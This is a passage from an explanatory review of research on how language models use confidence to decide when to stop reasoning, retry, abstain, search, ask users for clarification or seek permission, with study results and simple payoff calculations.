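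The evidence is weaker for very long reasoning. About 40% of the chains in the two main experiments reached the 4,096-token limit before they finished. When the researchers raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the smallest model, the chains that were still running after 4,096 tokens gained 7.9 points, but the confidence interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and all the problems were mathematical. The results could differ for larger models or long agent tasks.

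### A fixed budget as the rival

If the main benefit of early stopping is that it uses less computation, the obvious alternative is to give every question the same number of tokens. This requires no confidence signal and interrupts the model only once. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on 15 combinations of models and tasks.

The operator first limits how many questions early stopping may lose, for example to 5% of all questions. A question is "lost" if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but early stopping does not. A stopping rule qualifies if a rule that broke the limit would be unlikely to lose so few questions in a calibration set. With 99 calibration questions, a rule that loses 5% of questions has a 3.9% chance of losing at most one of them, so at the usual 5% significance level a qualifying rule may lose one question but not two. Because a small calibration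 set allows so few losses, the operator has to choose a cautious rule.

The learned rule was a simple classifier that used the number of tokens so far, the confidence and entropy of the provisional answer, its agreement with earlier answers, and how often words like "wait" appeared in the reasoning. On average it saved 22.7% of tokens, compared with 20.5% for the fixed budget. The results varied widely between tasks, as those for Qwen3-32B show.

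| Task | Fixed budget | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 18.3% | 28.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice, many subjects) | 33.4% | 19.2% |

The fixed budget did well on MMLU-Pro partly because the models answered 18% to 41% of the questions incorrectly even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions cannot lower accuracy, and a fixed budget cuts short every long one. On GPQA-Diamond, some correct answers appeared very late in the reasoning. A budget long enough for those questions saved little reasoning on the rest, whereas the learned rule could stop earlier on them.

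Dong and colleagues tested four rules, each based on a single signal (confidence, entropy, a jump in confidence or agreement between answers), and let the procedure choose among them. The chosen rule still saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer, it can meet the 5% limit only with a strict threshold, which rarely stops reasoning early. Comparing a confidence or entropy rule only with full reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the signal was necessary for the reported savings, since a fixed budget might save as much.

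The learned rule's advantage also depends on the cost of checking whether to stop. It interrupted the model at up to 14 checkpoints, which adds little to the cost if the server can reuse the text it has already processed, but more if the developer has to resend the reasoning each time. On mathematics with Qwen3 models, the learned rule lost its lead when each resent token cost between 2.6% and 7.9% as much as a generated one. Dong and colleagues put the typical price without reuse at about 25%. Checking less often reduces the cost but can miss chances to stop.

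The limit on lost questions holds only for the kind of task used in calibration. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one task and used it on another, it lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new task brought the losses back below the limit every time. An operator whose questions stay similar can recalibrate this way, but a general assistant receives many kinds of question and may not know which kind comes next.

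### Stopping without calibration data

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, tried to avoid calibration altogether. Their method treats each part of the reasoning as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that a signal, such as the stability of the provisional answer, will keep moving in one direction:

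wealth = Π (1 + λᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the evidence from step *i*, between −1 and 1, and λᵢ is the stake, which is at most one half and depends only on earlier steps. If the signal has no real tendency in that direction, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the software checks. With α = 0.05, the method stops when wealth reaches 20. At the maximum stake, eight steps in a row with φ = 1 are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

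The method runs two bets at once. One gains when the signal is above its slow-moving average, and leads the model to give its current answer. The other gains each time the signal falls, and leads the model to give up and pass the question to a fallback. Because both bets depend on changes in the signal rather than its absolute level, the same α can apply to different models and tasks.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with one that calibrates its thresholds on 50 questions. Averaged over three models and four mathematics tests, with at most half the usual tokens, their method reached 57.4% accuracy and the best version of the calibrated method reached 44.1%. When neither method could give up early, the scores were much closer, at 56.7% and 54.5%. Full reasoning reached 72.6%, so halving the tokens substantially reduced accuracy with either method.

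The guarantee covers false alarms about the signal, not wrong answers. A model that settles on a wrong answer and repeats it gives real evidence of stability, so the method can stop there without breaking its guarantee. Dong and colleagues' limit does cover correct answers lost by stopping early, but only while the questions resemble those used for calibration.

### Deciding whether to think at all

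Skipping the reasoning on easy questions can save more computation than stopping it early. The system must decide to skip before there is any reasoning to inspect, much as a feeling of knowing comes before a search of memory. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, tested whether early-stopping signals still work at that point by giving the model a short, fixed text in place of its reasoning and applying each stopping rule once.

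No method was reliable across models and tasks, though signals from inside the model generally worked better than prompting the model for a judgment. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, a stopping rule based on verbal confidence cut tokens by 56.7%, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.6%. A rule based on token probabilities preserved accuracy but saved only 4.6% of tokens.

### How deployed models set their thinking length

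Developers of deployed models use both fixed and adaptive limits. Alibaba's Qwen3 models let the user set a thinking budget. Anthropic's older Claude models did too, and Docker's developer guide lists a range of 1,024 to 32,768 tokens. Newer Claude models determine how much to reason, and Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error if a developer sets a fixed budget, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*.

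Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, as of July 2026, describes Claude as judging how complex each request is and whether thinking for longer is likely to produce a better answer. In principle, this is the same question as the value of computation, although Claude makes the judgment itself instead of applying an external threshold. Claude can also think between actions, such as after seeing a test result. Developers set one of five effort levels. At the lowest, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At the default level, "high", it almost always thinks, and at "max" there is no constraint on how deeply it can think.

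Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before it checks in with the user. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask for missing context than to use tokens working it out.

Developers can also use the prompt to ask for more or less thinking, but the effect can depend on the wording. Anthropic warns that less thinking may reduce quality on tasks that need it. It advises developers to run a sample of their own requests with and without such instructions and compare token use, response time and answer quality.

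## Deciding which problems deserve another attempt

When an agent finishes a chain of reasoning, it can submit its answer or keep working on the problem. It can extend or revise the same attempt, make several independent attempts and choose among them, or try again only when its confidence is low. With the last option, the agent uses more compute on some problems than on others, so this works only if low confidence indicates that another attempt would solve the problem.

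### Revising an answer or starting again

When a model makes several independent attempts at a question, a vote among them usually decides the final answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time (*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, 2025). A majority vote needs 40 attempts to reach 90% accuracy. If correct answers counted twice as much as wrong ones, fewer than ten attempts would be enough.

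Revision needs fewer attempts but can spoil correct answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a rule for when it pays. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it loses. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if *p* is less than *r*/(*r* + *d*). If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (*r*) and spoils 10% of right ones (*d*), *p* must be below two thirds. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 5 percentage points, and one that starts at 80% loses 4. An informative confidence signal could help select which answers to revise, because *p* is lower among the answers a model doubts.

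Seeing a wrong attempt can also make a model's next attempt worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two failed solutions and told them to check each before solving the problem. Performance typically fell by 10% to 20%, and by less in the strongest models. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions resembled the failed ones in structure. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

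The evidence on whether to extend one attempt or make several is mixed. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that refining an answer beat parallel voting with the same amount of computation. But Cheng and colleagues found that repeated refinement lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, while voting raised it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on long sequences of steps, voting fell well short of a chain of thought that used the same number of tokens. Combining the approaches may work better on long tasks. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks.

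### The metacognitive harness

A harness is the software that surrounds a model and controls how it runs. The one in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* uses confidence to decide which problems get more attempts:

1. Before solving a problem, the model gives a feeling-of-knowing score from 0 to 1 and a short reason for it. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. The model solves the problem, scores its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1, and explains the score.
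3. A classifier uses both scores to decide whether to accept the answer or try again, with a maximum of four attempts.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, its confidence in them and its reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning. The prompt asks it to try a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model reads their reasoning and answers in random order and selects one. It does not see the confidence scores and cannot write a new answer.

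The researchers call the second score a "judgment of learning", but in psychologists' terms it is retrospective confidence.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between pairs of scores that tend to go with right answers and pairs that tend to go with wrong answers. The researchers fitted it separately for each model, using 100 problems that were not in the main tests.

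Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a score of 0.30 before solving an easy programming problem and 0.99 afterwards. The harness accepted the answer, which was correct. On a question about where a Ming general suffered his first major defeat, the model's score fell from 0.30 to 0.18. It named a different Vietnamese province in each of four attempts, so a vote would have been tied, but the selector picked the correct one.

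The main test used 1,859 questions on science, programming and images, all with Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| One attempt, made to reason for longer | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Critique and revision | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, ranked by a separate reward model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts and an aggregator | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
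| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than making four attempts and having an aggregator model read them all and give a final answer, and it cost little more than half as much. About 60% of its lead came from the questions with images, where the aggregator scored 36.5%, barely above a single attempt. Besides using confidence differently, the harness gives feedback to each retry and has its own way of selecting an answer, and either could account for some of the lead.

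### Which models have usable signals

The researchers first tested whether nine models had signals good enough to control retries. Without the harness, reasoning length did not reliably follow a model's confidence. When confident, Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time, while several open models reasoned for longer.

For each model, the researchers measured the AUROC and ECE of the score before solving, the score after solving, and the classifier's combination of the two. To pass, a model needed an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15 on all three. Only Sonnet 4.6 passed.

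Usable signals are probably more common than this suggests. Most of the failures were in the calibration of the raw scores, which the classifier corrects. GPT-OSS had an ECE of 0.41 after solving, but its AUROC was 0.87, well above Sonnet's 0.75. The combined score passed both tests in eight of the nine models, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed only on calibration (0.19). These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best of 134 classifier settings for each model using the same 100 problems. They ran the full harness only on Sonnet, so it is unclear whether the other models would benefit from it.

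A confidence score that is informative on one set of problems may not be informative on another. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.6 separately on mathematics, logic puzzles and trivia. In mathematics, the model's confidence before solving was no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but its confidence afterwards was informative (0.79). On the logic puzzles, its confidence became less reliable after solving, with AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70 and ECE rising from 0.34 to 0.47. A classifier fitted to a mixture of problems could therefore rely on the less informative of the two scores for a particular subject.

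### Whether confidence picks the right problems

More attempts tend to raise accuracy however an agent allocates them. To show that choosing problems by confidence helps, researchers have to compare it with giving the same number of retries to random problems. The harness study tested this on 100 questions, along with other changes to the design.

| Version | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
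| One attempt | 44.0% | 1.00 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Random retries | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| No score before solving | 45.0% | 2.83 |
| No score after solving | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| No feedback from earlier attempts | 45.0% | 4.00 |
| Earlier reasoning shown in full | 40.0% | 3.09 |

The harness scored 1.3 points higher than random retries, which is well within the margin of error. The harness's 95% confidence interval was 37% to 57%, and the interval for random retries, 43% to 48%, includes the harness's score. If the two versions differed on 10% of questions, a 1.3-point gap would need roughly 2,400 questions to reach two standard errors. The poor result with full reasoning fits the finding that failed attempts mislead later ones, but it also comes from only 100 questions.

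When the harness used the signal to stop after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. But a low score does not show that another attempt would succeed, or that the selector would choose the new answer.

Accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.42 on low-confidence problems and from 0.36 to 0.55 on medium-confidence ones, but fell from 0.67 to 0.64 on high-confidence ones. The harness gave low- and medium-confidence problems nearly the maximum number of attempts and high-confidence problems far fewer, so the gains may reflect the extra attempts as well as the choice of problems. The fall on high-confidence problems suggests that retries sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

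In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule for agents that search the web. The agent starts again whenever its stated confidence is below a threshold, up to ten attempts. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, this raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts. A vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. The agent's stated confidence was far too high but still useful, because accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%. However, Ou and colleagues did not compare their rule with random retries.

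*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a related study, did make such a comparison. A cheap system checked factual claims and passed those it was unsure about to a stronger model. Passing on uncertain claims beat passing on random ones at all six budgets, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but only one of these gains was outside the range that random choices produced. Passing on a random 31% of claims cost $2.81 per thousand and scored 73.4%. Sending every claim to the stronger model cost $8.93 per thousand and scored 73.8%, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Most of the saving therefore came from using the stronger model less often, whichever claims it received.

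### Choosing among attempts at one problem

The harness hides each attempt's stated confidence from its selector because that confidence hardly varied between attempts at the same problem. The standard deviation of stated confidence was typically 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 between problems. In the 100-question test, always choosing the most confident of four attempts scored 44%, the same as making one attempt.

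Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, nevertheless got good results by filtering attempts at one problem by confidence. Their method, DeepConf, calculates confidence for each token from the probabilities of the *k* likeliest candidates:

token confidence = −(1/*k*) × Σ ln P(candidate)

The score is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities. With two candidates, a 50–50 split scores 0.69 and a 99–1 split scores 2.31. DeepConf averages these scores over windows of 2,048 tokens, since an average over the whole chain can hide a passage where confidence was low. It then rates each attempt by its least confident windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. Finally, it drops the lowest-rated attempts and takes a weighted vote among the rest.

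When an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made 512 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, keeping only the 10% with the most confident endings raised its accuracy from 82.3% to 87.4%. The same filter raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 97.0% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one problem on the 30-problem test, but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on another competition, HMMT 2025. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confidence in wrong answers, and suggest keeping 90% of attempts as a safer choice. A second version of the method abandons an attempt as soon as its confidence drops too low, and stops making new attempts once the answers largely agree. It used 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the mathematics tests than a vote over all attempts.

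Both findings can hold because a signal that is good at comparing problems may be useless for comparing attempts at the same problem. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and states the corresponding percentage as its confidence in every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and a good guide to which questions need more work, but it can't help choose between answers to the same question because they all get the same score.

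On average across nine models, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question 56.1% of the time when models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The figure was 59.0% for average token probability and 62.3% for the probability that the model gives to its answer being correct. Asking for a yes or no was the best-calibrated method but had the lowest figure, 52.2%. Signals based on probabilities can therefore reveal differences between attempts that a stated percentage misses.

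The number of attempts also matters, because a weak signal can help DeepConf with hundreds of attempts but be of little use to a harness with four. Suppose that 205 of 512 attempts are right and the other 307 agree on the same wrong answer, so a plain vote fails. If a filter keeps 16% of the right attempts and 6% of the wrong ones, about 33 right and 18 wrong attempts remain, and the vote succeeds. With bell-shaped scores, this requires an AUROC of only about 0.65. Using the same signal to choose between one right attempt and one wrong one would give the wrong answer about a third of the time.

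Stated confidence may be more useful when attempts uncover different evidence. On BrowseComp, weighting ten attempts by stated confidence raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 47.5% to 52.2%, perhaps because some searches found the right source and others did not.

It is less clear that DeepConf's score measures certainty. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. A longer chain has more windows, so its lowest window tends to score lower by chance, and wrong chains tend to be longer. Among attempts at the same competition problem, the score had an AUROC of 0.59, while preferring shorter chains gave 0.72. On school mathematics, the two were about equal. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance on either set. Results may differ for larger models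 and harder problems, but tests of this kind of filter should include chain length as a baseline.

An agent that can test its attempts may not need confidence to choose among them. Yang and colleagues had five models each write three programs for each of 100 tasks. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while asking the model to pick one gave 376. In many of the failures, the model returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. The mathematics problems had no such tests. On those, the model's own choice with the same fallback was right for 186 of 292 sets of attempts and a vote was right for 182, a difference that could easily be chance.

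## Deciding whether to answer, look something up or ask

An agent that still doubts its answer after using up its attempts at a question can answer anyway, decline, search for information or ask someone. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm an error would do, and whether a person or source can supply the missing information.

### The payoff threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and abstaining earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

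*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *c*) is greater than *c*, so the agent should answer when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 3 points, the threshold for answering is a 0.75 chance of being right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. If there is no penalty for errors, as in most graded tests, the threshold is zero, and any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

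The rule compares confidence with a fixed number, so the confidence has to be calibrated. When *c* is 3, an agent that reports 80% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time would answer and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

The agent also loses points for searching or taking up a person's time. In the table, *c* is 3, and the penalty is 0.1 points for a search and 0.4 for asking a person, who always gives the right answer. The agent can still abstain after a search.

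| Question | Chance of being right now | Chance after a search | Score: answer now | Score: search | Score: ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| An obscure date | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| What the user prefers | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The agent is equally unsure of the date and the preference, but it should search for the first and ask about the second. Having the option to search also means the agent should be more confident before it answers directly. If a search with a penalty of *k* would raise the chance of being right to *s*, and the agent would then answer, it should skip the search only if *p* is above *s* − *k*/(1 + *c*). For the obscure date, that threshold is 0.925.

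### Do models abstain when they are unsure?

Researchers have let monkeys decline tests. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar choice. The study had four phases, and its main results come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer all 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each option it chose and rescaled these probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

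In the second phase, GPT-4o could abstain. It did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. According to a curve fitted to its choices, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The confidence recorded in the first phase predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily Wikipedia could supply relevant text, but its pseudo-R² was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is a useless predictor and 1 is a perfect one.

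Whether this abstention was worthwhile depends on *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, so its score improves only if *c* is above about 1.5. At *c* = 3, its score rises from −452 to −102, but an agent that never answered would score 0. A threshold of 77% would suit that penalty, but GPT-4o applied it loosely and answered many questions that fell below it.

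The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers used a version of concept injection on 500 questions, adding a pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it. The pattern was the difference in average activations between 25 other questions where the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 where it favoured the answer only slightly. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, about 28% with no push, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

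In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still affected its decision about as much as the threshold did. But it didn't follow the threshold accurately. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the instruction called for an answer.

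Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models analyzed, even after the researchers accounted for confidence based on probabilities. This is surprising because verbal confidence predicted whether answers were right less well than probability-based confidence did.

### What the mediation analysis can show

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the added pattern changed Gemma's confidence or its rule for acting on confidence. They used a mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the routes it might take. The two routes were a shift in probability from the abstention option to the best answer, and a change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence.

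The strength of a route is the intervention's effect on the intermediate variable multiplied by that variable's effect on abstention. For the shift in probability, these effects were about 0.11 and −5.15, and their product, calculated before rounding, was −0.55. This was 67% of the total effect of −0.82 (in log-odds). The change in policy accounted for 26%.

This division assumes that the shift in confidence comes before the decision and that no unmeasured factor influences both. The researchers controlled the intervention, so its overall effect on abstention is causal, but they did not control the intermediate variables separately. They compared each question with itself, which removes fixed differences between questions. When they also controlled for difficulty, the first route's share was 71%.

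Another problem is that Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than every answer. The supposed intermediate variable is therefore almost the same as the outcome. The added pattern may also partly represent a tendency to abstain, because it came from comparing answers with abstention. The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention, and that confidence is probably part of it, but the 67% figure adds little to this evidence.

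The study has other limits. The models are old by late 2026, the questions were factual and multiple-choice, and the models had to answer without reasoning. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time. For Gemma's fourth phase, they chose from 20 prompts the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The second-phase prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so GPT-4o's 77% partly reflects the prompt.

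### When errors become expensive

Models adjust their behaviour much less when they have to work out the confidence threshold themselves. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) told models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error, which varied from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. The models almost never abstained, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

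The researchers then applied the payoff threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the models. On a set of very difficult expert questions, this raised the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, divided by one plus the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 with penalties of 10 or more. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was too high for the threshold to remove enough errors.

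A developer who knows the payoffs can therefore gain by calculating the threshold in software, but should first calibrate the confidence on similar questions.

### Answering or delegating

In the experiments so far, a model could abstain because a question looked hard rather than because of any signal about its own knowledge. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), Christopher Ackerman, who is not the psychologist behind the diminishing criterion model, designed two games to separate these two explanations.

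In the Delegate Game, the model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions, then either answers each question itself or passes it to the teammate. To maximise the team's correct answers, it should delegate when the teammate is more likely to be right. Ackerman measured how closely each model's choices matched whether it had answered the same questions correctly before, controlling for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty.

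Many models delegated more on questions they had previously got wrong, and newer models did so more than older ones. However, the correlation between delegating and earlier errors was at most about 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. When Ackerman used the entropy of the model's earlier answer instead of its correctness, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Entropy gives a fairer test of control, because a model may respond to its uncertainty even when that uncertainty predicts accuracy poorly.

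Ackerman calls the ability limited partly because visible signs of difficulty often predicted the models' choices at least as well as these internal signals. Several models also misread the signs, delegating more questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. Some models, including GPT-5, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

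The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but isn't shown that answer, and has to give a different one. Models may change their answers by chance, so Ackerman compared the result with a version in which the earlier answer had merely been lost. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Only three models, all from OpenAI, succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that couldn't be explained by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly.

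### Searching when uncertain

FLARE, an early method from 2023, uses a language model's uncertainty to decide when to search. The model drafts its next sentence, and FLARE checks the probability of each token. If any falls below a threshold, FLARE uses the draft as a search query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results. This avoids searching at every step, but a rare word can trigger a needless search, and FLARE does not search when the model assigns high probability to every token of a false sentence.

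Agents now usually decide when to call a tool, and they often decide badly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. By that measure, the models were wrong about whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

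The direction of the errors varied. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B used the calculator needlessly on 38.2% of problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B missed necessary calls on 39.0%. This definition of need is strict, because a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing a tool, even though 90% would sometimes be high enough to answer under the payoff threshold.

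A probe could often read from the models' hidden states whether a tool was necessary, and it was right in most of the cases where the models chose wrongly. When the researchers used the probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The larger drop on arithmetic makes sense because long calculations look hard, while a question about an obscure fact may not. The probe may therefore rely partly on how hard a question looks, a shortcut that confidence probes can also learn.

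*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar signal in six models, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC stayed above 0.83 within each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard), so the signal did more than tell those levels apart. Without guidance, the models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

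Telling the models to use tools sparingly worked poorly because it also suppressed necessary calls. For one Qwen model, each avoided call reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Sun and colleagues instead used the probe to choose whether the model's response would begin with a statement that it needed a tool or that it did not. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

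Low certainty is a reason to search only if the answer exists somewhere. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. The problem was worst in reasoning models, in long conversations and when search results were noisy. Models abstained more often when the results included direct evidence that the question had no answer, but searches rarely return such evidence.

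### Asking what the user meant

When only the user has the missing information, the agent has to ask. Like further thinking, a question is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does. If two readings of a request lead to the same edit, the agent knows how to proceed even if it is unsure which one the user meant.

*CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so the study also tested clear instructions. The agent judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Other methods that asked questions at similar rates differed considerably in this accuracy. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that in software work, extra questions waste the user's effort and can fill the model's context with irrelevant replies.

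Agents are least likely to notice a missing rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of 48 computer tasks and ran them with 20 combinations of model and harness. No one replied to the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of replies by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result with full instructions.

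| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that lacks a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that lacks the constraints can finish the job without becoming less confident. The last row is a harsh measure because the agents were never told the rules they broke, but users leave out rules in practice too. The tendency to ask also depends on the harness as well as the model. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

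### Robots that ask for help

An operator may want a limit on errors rather than a threshold based on payoffs. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots, sets such a limit with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible options. A language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability. The robot acts if the set contains only one action, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

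Suppose the operator accepts errors on 10% of tasks and has 99 past tasks with known correct actions:

1. For each past task, record the probability that the model gave to the correct action.
2. Use the tenth-lowest of these probabilities as the cutoff.
3. On a new task, keep every action whose probability is at or above the cutoff.
4. Act if exactly one action remains, and ask if there are several or none.

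With a cutoff of 0.2, a robot that assigns one action a probability of 0.9 goes ahead. If someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and it assigns probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 to two bowls, it asks which one.

If the new task resembles the old ones, the probability assigned to its correct action is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it falls below the cutoff at most 10% of the time. When the correct action stays in the set, the robot either takes it or asks a person. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot errs on at most 10% of tasks.

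This works even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, but if they rank actions badly, the cutoff will be low and the robot will ask constantly. The limit is also an average over tasks, and it counts all errors equally, even though microwaving a metal bowl is worse than microwaving the wrong plastic one.

### Certainty about permission and consequences

An agent can be sure of all the facts and still be wrong to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a generated file to the Trash is a reasonable way to carry out the request, but deleting it permanently may not be, even if the agent knows exactly which files are generated.

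The payoff calculation extends to such cases. Let *q* be the probability that the user would approve the action, *L* the loss if the agent acts and the user would not have approved, and *k* the price of asking. An approved action is worth 1. Acting at once earns *q* − *L*(1 − *q*) on average. Asking first earns *q* − *k*, because the agent then acts only with approval. The agent should therefore ask rather than act when

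*L*(1 − *q*) > *k*

Suppose the agent is 95% sure of approval and the penalty for asking is 0.4 points. If an unwanted action can be undone for a penalty of 2 points, the expected loss from acting is 0.1 points and the agent should go ahead. If the damage is permanent and the penalty is 100 points, the expected loss is 5 points and it should ask. Greater certainty about which file is which would not change either decision.

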